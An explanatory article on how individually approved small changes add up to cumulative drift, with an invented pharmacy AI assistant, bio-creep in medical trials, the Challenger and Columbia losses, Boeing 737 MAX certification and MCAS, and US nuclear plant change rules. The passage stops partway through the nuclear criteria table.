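# How Small Approved Changes Add Up: Cumulative Drift in Aircraft, Reactors, Medical Devices and AI Models

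## How small approved changes add up to a different system

Cumulative drift is the total difference between the current system and the last version anyone assessed as a whole, when that difference has built up through changes that reviewers approved individually as minor. It can arise in any product that stays in use for years while its makers keep changing it, such as an aircraft, nuclear plant, medical device or AI model.

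In an invented example, a chain of pharmacies introduces an AI assistant that drafts answers to customers' questions about medicines. Before the launch, an outside team examines the whole service. The assistant scores 95 on a 100-point safety test, it serves ten branches, and a pharmacist reads each of its roughly 200 daily drafts before it goes out. Over the next year the chain approves twelve updates, one a month. Six of them swap in a newer version of the underlying model. The others add a website, extend the service to fifty branches, allow follow-up questions, record the medicines a customer has mentioned, let a family share one account, and shorten the answers. Each month a reviewer compares the new version only with last month's, finds no important difference and signs off, so by the end of the year nobody has examined the whole service in its current form.

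### Terms

A baseline is the version of a system, with its recorded safety evidence, that a reviewer compares a change against. The pharmacy used a moving baseline, in which each approved version became the baseline for the next, so each comparison covered only one month's change. With a fixed baseline, the reviewer would have compared every new version with the launch version and measured the total change.

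A full assessment examines the whole system and the assumptions behind its approval, not only what has changed. Re-baselining means fully assessing the current system and making the result the baseline for later changes. With a moving baseline, the newest version becomes the baseline without a full assessment. A trigger is a condition that makes a full assessment compulsory, such as a change of a certain size, a date or a test result. A change budget limits the total deterioration that a series of changes may cause before a full assessment is required.

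With AI models, it can be unclear what counts as the same system. A developer may train a model further, train a smaller model on its outputs (distillation), combine the weights of several models (merging) or reuse the data from an old model in a new one. A model lineage consists of the models that descend from one another in these ways and the order in which they arose.

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope includes the assumptions the argument depends on.

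### Addition

Suppose the pharmacy's rule lets each update score up to 1 point below its predecessor. Twelve updates can then take the assistant from 95 to 83 without breaking the rule. If the rule instead forbids any score more than 3 points below the original, the lowest passing score is 92. Updates that score 94, 93 and 92 pass, and the fourth, at 91, fails. In general, a tolerance of *m* per step allows a loss of up to *n* × *m* after *n* steps, so the allowed loss keeps growing as long as the updates continue.

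Medical statisticians call this kind of cumulative drift bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most a set margin worse than the existing one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment passes and becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* works through four such trials in a row, with treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care, each compared only with its immediate predecessor. Poorly run trials make it easier for a treatment to pass. If a tenth of the patients switch to the other group's treatment, the groups' results become more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

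Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated each of 174 trials 10,000 times to estimate how often a treatment that passed would actually be worse than the old one. Under their middle assumption, that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse, the median across trials was 56%. The margins therefore filtered out some worse treatments, but in most trials a treatment that passed was still more likely than not to be worse than the old one. The result depends on the assumed starting share, and it covers single trials rather than an actual chain of successive treatments.

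*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compares the two kinds of baseline for medical AI software. One policy accepts any update that is acceptable relative to the first approved model. The other compares each update with the current model, which pushes the software to keep improving. A fixed baseline provides no such push. If good updates had raised the pharmacy's assistant from 95 to 99, a floor of 92 would still let later updates lower it to 3 points below its original score. Under either policy, a bad update can also pass a test by chance, and this becomes more likely over a long series of tests. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that put no limit on the error across the whole series, including both of these.

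A reviewer can apply both comparisons at once by requiring each update to stay within 1 point of its predecessor and within 3 points of the original.

### Why "no important difference" does not carry over

A reviewer who finds no important difference between each version of a system and the next can't be certain that there is none between the first and the last. That would follow if "no important difference" were a transitive relation, meaning that whenever it held between A and B and between B and C, it also held between A and C. Equality is transitive, but being within one point is not. For example, 95 is within one point of 94, and 94 is within one point of 93, but 95 is two points from 93.

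When updates are judged on two measures, a series of acceptable updates can make a system worse on both. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. Take a diagnostic program with a sensitivity of 90% (the share of ill patients it flags), a specificity of 90% (the share of healthy ones it clears) and a margin of 2 points. An update to 88.5% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity is acceptable, since specificity improves and sensitivity falls by only 1.5 points. A second update to 89% on both is also acceptable, since sensitivity improves and specificity falls by only 1.5 points. The program is now worse on both measures than when it began, a change that would have been unacceptable under the same rule as a single update. Five such pairs of updates would lower both measures to 85%, although each of the ten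 updates improved one of them.

The sorites paradox, which ancient writers credit to Eubulides of Miletus, has the same structure (*soros* is Greek for heap). If a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then after enough removals a single grain is a heap. Some philosophers reply that a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can know the number. Others say that "heap" applies by degrees, so each removal makes the description a little less true and the small losses add up.

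A regulator can set a minimum score of 92 without resolving the paradox. But the drop from 92 to 91 is no more significant than any other one-point drop. A developer whose update scores 91 will point this out and ask for an exception, which raises the paradox again.

### Interaction

The feature that keeps a list of a customer's medicines makes the assistant's answers more accurate, and a reviewer looking at it alone has no reason to object. Family accounts also look harmless. But with both features, the assistant can give a daughter advice based on her father's prescriptions.

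Total risk after *n* changes has this form:

$$R = R_0 + \sum_i r_i + \sum_{i<j} r_{ij} + \dots$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting risk, $r_i$ is what change *i* adds on its own, $r_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having changes *i* and *j* together, and the dots stand for groups of three or more. The number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so twenty changes have 190 pairs. They also have 1,140 groups of three, and reviewing changes one at a time covers none of these combinations. Suppose the starting risk is 100 units and each of the twenty changes adds 0.5 on its own. Adding up the individual effects gives a total of 110. If the average pair adds another 0.2, less than half as much as a single change, the total is 148.

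The risk in real systems is usually lower than that. Most pairs of changes don't interact, some combinations lower the risk, and engineers divide systems into separate modules partly to keep the $r_{ij}$ near zero. Testing the complete assistant after every update also helps, because the test runs with all the earlier changes in place. But it catches only problems that its questions cover, and a test written before the family accounts were added has no question about a father and a daughter.

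In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen maps the decisions that combined in the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had also moved it to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. The people who made these decisions worked in different departments, and each was trying to cut costs. None of them could see how far the others had weakened the ship's defences. Rasmussen adds that such a combination is easy to find in an accident analysis but very hard to see during daily operations.

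### Lapsed assumptions

The outside team approved the pharmacy's assistant partly because a pharmacist would read every draft. With 200 drafts in an eight-hour day, the pharmacist had 144 seconds for each. The website doubled the number of drafts, the new branches multiplied it by five, and follow-up questions doubled it again. At 4,000 drafts a day, the pharmacist has 7.2 seconds for each. The pharmacist still opens every draft, as required, but the check has become a formality. The safety test cannot detect this because it measures the assistant, not the pharmacist. A fixed baseline made up only of test scores therefore stops small changes in those scores from adding up, but misses assumptions that no longer hold.

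One remedy is to write the assumptions down. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen asked for the preconditions of safe operation to be stated more explicitly and communicated better to the people who run the plant. Buhl and colleagues sketch how a safety case for an AI model could do this. Their example includes a buffer for the capability gains expected from a year of better prompting and supporting software, and from additional training equal to 10% of the computation used in the original training. Once those gains use up the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This only works for assumptions that somebody thought to record, and people tend to leave out those that seem too obvious, such as the pharmacist's 144 seconds.

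### Approved drift and tolerated rule-breaking

Researchers also use "drift" to describe people departing from the rules and their colleagues coming to accept it. An auditor can find this kind of drift by comparing practice with procedure, but will find no violations where every change was approved.

In his book *Friendly Fire*, the US Army officer Scott Snook gave the name "practical drift" to the rule-breaking kind of drift, in which practice slowly and steadily moves away from written procedure. He was explaining a 1994 accident in which two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over a no-fly zone in Iraq. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines the same accident.

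The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance", and in *System Effects* she describes something closer to approved drift than to rule-breaking. Before NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Before it lost Columbia in 2003, foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank and struck the craft. The design allowed for neither. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged it safe to fly, and NASA's formal pre-launch hearing, the Flight Readiness Review, ratified the judgement. Staff believed that because they had followed all the rules, they had done everything possible. The deviance was in the hardware, which did not behave as its designers had predicted. Many readers instead take the phrase to mean departures from safety protocols that become ingrained, which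 is how Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains it.

The acceptable amount of damage grew in the process. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA added each worse anomaly to its "experience base", which stretched like an elastic waistband, and then judged the next anomaly by the enlarged base. That is a moving baseline, applied to a standard of acceptance and not to a design. A false assumption helped it along, namely that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed. Engineers found after a cold-weather launch in January 1985 that gas had got as far as the second ring, and they still classed the event as tolerable, in part because such cold seemed unlikely to return. (Vaughan largely wrote this chapter of the board's report, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, so her account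 and the board's are one analysis and not two that agree.)

Vaughan argues that nobody caught the total change because senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their information, so every finding of "safe to fly" passed up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next. After Challenger, NASA redid its analysis of possible failures and reviewed every item on its list of critical parts, but the pattern returned with the foam. Vaughan attributes this to budgets, schedules and a safety office that still lacked independence, which the new hardware analysis did not change.

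Rasmussen's account covers both kinds of drift. He describes work as movement inside a space with three edges: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the safety boundary, beyond which performance is no longer functionally acceptable. People constantly try small variations, which he compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Management's pressure to avoid economic failure and workers' efforts to avoid a heavy workload both move work toward the safety boundary. Backup defences hide this movement because losing one has no visible effect while the others hold.

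Steady pressure matters because random changes partly cancel. If each of twelve updates were equally likely to gain or lose a point, the typical net change would be about 3.5 points (the square root of 12) in either direction. Steady pressure can make every update lose a point, for a total loss of 12. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this migration in a computer simulation, which supports the logic of the account but doesn't show how often organisations behave that way.

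### The case for approving changes one at a time

Requiring a full assessment for every change would be expensive and would delay repairs. Suppose the pharmacy chain discovers that its assistant gives a wrong dose for children, and the outside team needs ten weeks for each assessment. The chain would have to run the faulty version for ten weeks or close the service. Developers would also have a reason to save up their changes and release them together, which would make it harder to tell which one caused a fault.

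A proven design has evidence of reliability that a new design lacks. If a machine has run for 30 million hours without a certain failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 divided by the hours run, or one per 10 million hours. For a replacement tested for 3,000 hours without that failure, the same rule supports only a limit of one per 1,000 hours. This is a good reason to modify an old design, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, instead of starting again. But the old hours count as evidence for the new version only to the extent that the two are alike in ways that affect that failure.

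Many small changes make a system safer. When Feng and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration approved medical algorithms in a frozen state and required a separate review for each later update, which gave up much of the benefit of software that can learn from a growing range of patients. Freezing is also a drawback when the patient population changes, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) argues for methods that can find and approve beneficial updates in that situation. Feng and colleagues do not assume that manufacturers act in good faith, noting that they have altered products merely to hamper competitors or extend patents. But in their simulations, which assumed an unchanging patient population, approval policies that limited errors across the whole series of updates controlled bio-creep while still allowing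 most of the useful updates.

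## The Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. A manufacturer that later changes the design can usually apply to amend the certificate instead of seeking a new one. The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 in December 1967, and in March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to the same certificate. Two MAX 8s crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then examined, among other things, whether half a century of amendments had led the FAA to approve an aircraft that nobody had assessed as a whole.

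### Fifty years of amendments

After the crashes, the US Secretary of Transportation asked five aviation experts to review the FAA's certification process. Their *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) lists 14 models on the certificate by 2018, the 737-100 and 13 later models that each needed an amendment. Boeing calls the three generations after the first the Classic, the Next Generation and the MAX. The table shows one model from each generation, with rounded figures for its heaviest version.

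| Model | FAA approval | Engine and fan diameter | Length | Maximum take-off weight | Main cockpit instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 | December 1967 | JT8D, about 1 m | 28.7 m | 50 tonnes | Dials |
| 737-300 (Classic) | November 1984 | CFM56-3, 1.5 m | 33.4 m | 63 tonnes | Dials, later some electronic displays |
| 737-800 (Next Generation) | March 1998 | CFM56-7B, 1.55 m | 39.5 m | 79 tonnes | Six flat screens |
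| 737 MAX 8 | March 2017 | LEAP-1B, 1.76 m | 39.5 m | 82 tonnes | Four larger screens |

Boeing used the 737-800 as the baseline for the MAX 8, which is the same length and about 4% heavier. Compared with the 737-100, the MAX 8 is 38% longer and 64% heavier. The baseline had moved with each generation, and the last of the three weight increases was the smallest.

The number of amendments to a certificate is a poor measure of how much the design has changed. The Special Committee points out that the certificate for the Airbus A319, A320 and A321 has 43 amendments, many of which added a different engine to an otherwise unchanged airframe. The early decisions that still constrain the design matter more. The 737-100 sat low to the ground, which suited its narrow engines, but every later generation had wider ones. For the MAX, Boeing lengthened the nose landing gear and mounted the engines further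 forward and higher. Their new position increased the nose's tendency to rise when the aircraft was already flying nose-high, and Boeing used software to counter this.

### How the Changed Product Rule works

The FAA tightens its design standards from time to time. A new design must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for a certificate, but a changed design may keep some of the older ones. The Changed Product Rule, section 21.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, governs which older standards it may keep.

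Under the related section 21.19, the FAA first decides whether a change is *substantial*, meaning that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again. If it is, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how this worked for the MAX. The specialists judged the FAA's guidance insufficient because it concentrated on large structural changes and did not count changes in software or in the crew's role as substantial. There were also no criteria for deciding when a design's basic features had become too old to support the safety improvements in newer standards. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX could be approved as an amendment to the existing certificate.

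If a change is not substantial, the latest standards apply by default to everything the manufacturer changes and everything the change affects. The manufacturer may keep an earlier standard, though never one older than those already in the certificate, if the earlier standard is adequate and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The change is not *significant*.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
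- Meeting the latest standard would not contribute materially to safety, or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, the rule also requires it to consider the change together with all earlier relevant design changes and related revisions of the standards.

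Suppose a manufacturer makes each of four successive models 5% longer than the last. The fourth is about 22% longer than the original aircraft, and the FAA may call the fourth stretch significant for that reason, even though the earlier stretches were also 5%. The rule therefore takes accumulated change into account, but only to help decide which standards apply. If the FAA calls the stretch significant, the manufacturer shows that the longer fuselage and the parts it affects meet the newer standards. Nobody has to fully assess the aircraft that the four stretches have produced.

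The last condition in the list also matters more as a design ages. FAA guidance lets a manufacturer call compliance impractical when the cost is out of proportion to the safety benefit. With each generation that keeps an old system, more airlines have simulators for it and pilots trained on it, so replacing it becomes more expensive.

### What the rule covered on the MAX

Boeing applied for the amendment in January 2012 and classed 12 changes as significant. They included the engines and their mountings, the longer nose gear, new wingtips, a reshaped tail cone, electronically controlled spoilers (panels on the wing that reduce lift) and stronger wings, fuselage and main landing gear to carry the heavier engines. The eleventh item, "system revisions", covered changes to the flight controls, including the new software. Because Boeing had classed these changes as significant, the latest standards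 already applied to the changed areas, and looking back at earlier generations could not have added much.

According to the UK CAA's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet UK.TC.A.00004 for Boeing 737* (2022), the FAA certified the MAX 8 to Part 25, the US standards for large airliners, up to the 137th amendment, plus the 141st, with exceptions listed in a separate FAA paper. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that about 40 regulations had listed exceptions. The FAA still held some parts of the aircraft to standards from 1967, although Boeing compared the MAX with an aircraft from 1998.

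An unaffected part could escape examination even when the new software depended on it. The MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing had not changed them since the Next Generation, and none of the MAX's changes affected how they worked, so the rule did not require anyone to examine them again. But the new software acted on their readings, so a faulty sensor could now make the software move part of the tail. As in the pharmacy example, the problem was an interaction, here between an old component and a new one. The reviewers recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

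The reviewers also compared Boeing's practice with the purpose of section 21.101. The rule presumes that a change affects the whole aircraft, and the manufacturer has to show which areas it does not affect. Boeing instead presented each change and its affected areas separately, showed that they met the relevant regulation, and did most of its risk analyses on single changes or subsystems. The reviewers accepted that this process dealt effectively with discrete changes but found that it did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

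### An old standard for crew alerts

Newer airliners usually have a central system that collects faults, ranks them by urgency and displays them as messages. The 737 has kept an older arrangement of warning lights and separate indicators. The original Part 25 had no general section on crew alerts at all. The FAA added one, 25.1322, in its 38th amendment and replaced it with a much fuller version in the 131st, in 2010. The MAX had to meet only some of the new requirements, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review worked out paragraph by paragraph:

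| Requirement in the 2010 version | Status for the MAX |
|---|---|
| Alerts tell the crew what is wrong and are easy to notice and understand, even when there are several at once | Applied |
| Warnings, which need an immediate response, form the top category | Applied |
| Cautions, which need a later response, form the second category | Applied through an added condition equivalent to the older standard |
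| Advisories form a third category | Not applied |
| The system ranks alerts within a category where necessary | Applied |
| Warnings and cautions reach the crew through at least two senses | Not applied |
| The crew can acknowledge and silence attention-getting signals | Applied through an added condition |
| The design limits the effects of false and nuisance alerts | Not applied |
| Alerts follow set colours, and other instruments use those colours sparingly | Applied |

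Boeing argued for the exceptions mainly by saying that the MAX should resemble the Next Generation, since differences between the two might confuse pilots. That is a reasonable safety argument for pilots who fly both the MAX and an older 737, but it assumes that MAX pilots have flown the older aircraft. That assumption was sound for an aircraft that replaced older 737s, but it no longer held for one sold worldwide. Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed had gone straight to the MAX.

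The exceptions also weakened a newer standard, section 25.1302, which requires manufacturers to show that trained pilots can safely use the cockpit equipment, both item by item and in combination. Boeing applied this section only in part, but the official record of the MAX's certificate listed no exceptions to it, which suggested that Boeing had applied it to the entire aircraft. The reviewers add that section 25.1302 could not have applied fully, because it and section 25.1322 depend on each other.

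### How MCAS grew

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first wanted it for tight turns at high speed, in which the FAA required the control column to become steadily heavier as the pilot pulled back. Without MCAS, the MAX might not have met that requirement. A military tanker derived from the Boeing 767 already had a version of MCAS, which is partly why Boeing's engineers did not regard it as new.

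In flight tests, which began in January 2016, the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Because the air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, the software needed to move the stabiliser further, and Boeing raised the limit for one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The first version acted only if the angle of attack was high and the aircraft was under a high g-force, as in a tight turn. A slow approach to a stall involves no unusual g-force, so Boeing removed that condition. The final version acted on angle of attack alone, which it read from only one of the two sensors at a time.

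Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS covered Revision C of the software requirements, which applied only to high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had seen no need to revise its assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. A given movement of the stabiliser does have more effect at high speed, but the permitted movement had roughly quadrupled, and a false reading from one sensor could now produce it.

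Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds of a fault, taking one second to notice it and three to act. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time. The full 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds. The reviewers found no study that supported the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when pilots watched the autopilot constantly, and the FAA had written it for test pilots who knew which fault was coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

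MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had countered it. Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the stabiliser to its proper position each time. If a busy crew instead reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be one degree out of position after the first correction, two after the second and three after the third.

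The probability calculation relied on another generous assumption. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that it had to be no more likely than $10^{-7}$, or one in ten million. It multiplied the chance of the system failing by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

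With the second factor, a system could pass with a failure probability of one in ten thousand, a thousand times higher than would be allowed without it. The reviewers objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure is meant to help choose handling tests, and that manufacturers do not normally use it to show that a system is safe enough.

Another analysis did look at combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing studied only what it took to be the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing did not examine the lesser case, in which a single sensor gave false readings. Such readings produced misleading alerts on earlier 737s, and on the MAX they could also cause the nose to be pushed down. Boeing carried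 over its assumptions about how crews would respond without formally checking them.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Its pilots flew the MAX with the system working and with it switched off, according to the Special Committee. Neither test covered what would happen if MCAS was working but acting on false data. The FAA's procedures did not require tests that combined mechanical failures with human error. Both Boeing and the FAA expected pilots to recognise a faulty MCAS as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a checklist.

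Few people at the FAA could see how much MCAS had changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the system's extension to low speeds. Because the MAX was an amendment, Boeing submitted many documents as revisions of Next Generation documents, which scattered the description of MCAS among several of them. Separate groups at the FAA received details at different times. The reviewers believed that if FAA staff had had all the details, they would probably have demanded a special paper on this new use of the stabiliser. They also believed the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots normally use to raise and lower the nose.

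The FAA had also handed over much of the certification work. US law allows it to authorise a manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA initially delegated 35 of the MAX's 93 certification plans to Boeing, and it delegated more as the project went on. It kept the safety documents for MCAS at first but later delegated those too. Boeing's authorised unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

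Pilots knew even less. Boeing's draft manual for flight crews described MCAS, but the description was removed during certification. As a result, the FAA board that set the training requirements was not fully aware of the system. The board let pilots qualified on the 737-800 move to the MAX after training on the differences between the two.

### The crashes and the part the certificate played

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, a false angle-of-attack reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The same false reading set off a stall warning and other alerts, so the crews had to sort out several apparent problems at once.

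The reviewers could trace how certifying the MAX as an amendment contributed to this. It left the sensors outside the examination, allowed an alerting system without the newer protection against false alerts, and spread the description of MCAS across old documents. But MCAS itself was new, so the latest version of section 25.1309, the general standard for aircraft system safety, applied to it just as it would have on an all-new aircraft. Boeing also departed from its own safe-design instructions, under which engineers should try to remove a hazard, or guard against it in the design, before relying on pilots to deal with it. On the Lion Air aircraft, the faulty sensor was a second-hand part that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

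The safety assessment also fell behind the design within a single certification project. MCAS went from a limited system to a much more powerful one in about a year, but the assessment still reflected an earlier revision. This could also have happened under a new certificate.

### Three reviews

The Joint Authorities Technical Review and the Special Committee both concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules when they treated the MAX as an amendment. The Special Committee looked at the safety record of US aviation as a whole, called the regulatory system effective, and warned against dismantling delegation. Eight months later, after an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report noted that Boeing and the FAA both described the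 aircraft as compliant, and argued that two deadly crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system to be "fundamentally flawed".

The reviews disagreed partly because they had different tasks. The Special Committee described its approach as collaborative and did not set out to find fault or to evaluate the aircraft technically. The technical review team read Boeing's compliance documents for two weeks and looked closely at one system. It accepted the FAA's classification of the MAX but was less sure that the aircraft met every standard. For instance, it could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance with the current standard for autopilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected about 600,000 pages of records, conducted about two dozen official interviews and heard from whistleblowers.

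The House investigators put much more weight on conduct. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment among the main factors in their report. The investigators accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, a stronger charge than the technical review's finding that the information was fragmented. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan". Deliberate concealment would matter for any scheme that relies on manufacturers to describe their own changes, because better criteria for a significant change do not help a regulator who does not know about the change.

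In nearly all its interviews, the Special Committee asked whether applying for a new certificate would have brought more scrutiny and whether it would have produced a safer aircraft. Every expert answered no to both. The committee stated that new and amended certificates both lead to a safe product, and that amendments help safer aircraft replace ageing ones sooner. It added that the FAA should require more attention to the effect of multiple changes over time, including their combined effect on the crew.

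The answer about scrutiny is plausible for MCAS, which would have gone through much the same review. The answer about safety is harder to accept. A new certificate would have removed the exceptions for unchanged parts, and the alerting system did not meet the current standard, so Boeing would have had to redesign it or obtain some other relief from the FAA. Nobody can say whether better alerts would have saved either flight, but the aircraft would have been different. The committee's question also took the MAX's design as given. A manufacturer that had to certify every part afresh might have chosen a taller aircraft with room for large engines, and that aircraft might not have needed MCAS. But the manufacturer might also have delayed the new aircraft by years while airlines kept flying older ones. The committee relied on the consistent opinion of the people it interviewed, including FAA and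 Boeing staff, and did not analyze these alternatives.

The two expert reviews agreed about the sum of the changes. The technical review went further and recommended that the FAA evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews, in depth proportional to the change's effect.

### The 2020 Act and the remaining MAX models

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS. The software now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

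A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It told the FAA to work on revising the process for amended certificates so that reviewers consider a change in the context of the whole aircraft, in line with the technical review's main recommendation. The Act also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The technical review had also urged the FAA to update section 25.1309 on system safety. The FAA did so only in August 2024, although an advisory group had proposed the changes in 2001.

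The Act also barred the FAA from certifying a large airliner after 27 December 2022 unless the aircraft had a crew-alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise their response. This would have ended the exception for the 737. The two remaining MAX models, the shorter MAX 7 and the longer MAX 10, were not ready in time. Congress exempted them days after the deadline passed, but attached conditions for the whole MAX fleet. The aircraft must receive an additional source of angle-of-attack data, which a computer estimates from other measurements, and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years from the certification of the MAX 10 to retrofit the aircraft they already fly. The shut-off provides some of the protection against false alerts that the MAX 8 did not have to provide in 2017.

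On 3 August 2026, after a review of almost a decade, the FAA certified the MAX 7, again as an amendment. The FAA (2026) states that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting, and that it required changes to the flight-control software, the alerting system and the engine anti-ice system before approval. Boeing's *FAA certifies 737-7* (2026) reports 440 test flights and nearly 700 flight hours. The FAA examined this amendment far more closely than it had examined MCAS on the MAX 8, but only after two crashes, an Act of Congress and years of public attention. The difference supports the Special Committee's view that the type of certificate does not by itself determine the level of scrutiny.

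The MAX 10 was still awaiting certification at that point, and Boeing was aiming for later in 2026. The three-year retrofit period starts only when the FAA certifies that model. Airlines had received 2,360 MAX aircraft by the end of June 2026, and those without the new features can keep flying until at least 2029.

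## Changes at US nuclear plants without prior approval

The operator of a US nuclear plant can make many changes to it without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses it. Over the decades a plant runs, the operator replaces pumps, valves and instruments and rewrites procedures. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, governs such changes. Under this rule, first issued in 1962, the operator decides for each change separately whether the NRC must approve it in advance.

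The baseline for changes is the plant's final safety analysis report, which the operator submits when it applies for its licence. The report describes the plant and its operating limits. It also analyses how the plant would respond to assumed accidents, called design basis accidents, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. These analyses use deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

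### Which changes need approval

The operator first checks whether a proposed change would alter the technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets the limits most immediately important to public safety. If it would, the operator must apply for a licence amendment. A few subjects, such as emergency plans, have their own rules for changes. All other proposals go through screening, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for the agency's inspectors, describes as the operator's way of deciding whether a proposal needs an evaluation.

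A proposal needs an evaluation if it affects a design function (a task assigned to part of the plant in the safety report), the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the plant can perform it. New bearings for a pump may need an evaluation even if the report doesn't mention bearings, because the report describes what the pump must deliver. A proposal that affects none of these, such as a new job title, "screens out", which means the operator can go ahead without a written evaluation under section 50.59.

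The operator evaluates the remaining proposals against eight criteria and needs a licence amendment for any proposal that meets at least one. The examples below are based on the explanations in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that announced the present criteria.

| The change would... | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. make an accident more than minimally more frequent | Fatigue cracks become more likely to break a coolant pipe |
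| 2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely | Stress in a pipe exceeds what the engineering code allows |
| 3. more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident | The calculated radiation dose after a fuel-handling accident rises from 25 to 65 rem |
| 4. more than minimally increase the consequences of a malfunction | A failed waste tank would release more radioactive material |
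| 5. make a new type of accident possible | A new sequence of events could badly damage the metal casing of the fuel |
| 6. make possible a malfunction with a new result | A new connection lets one fault disable two backup systems |
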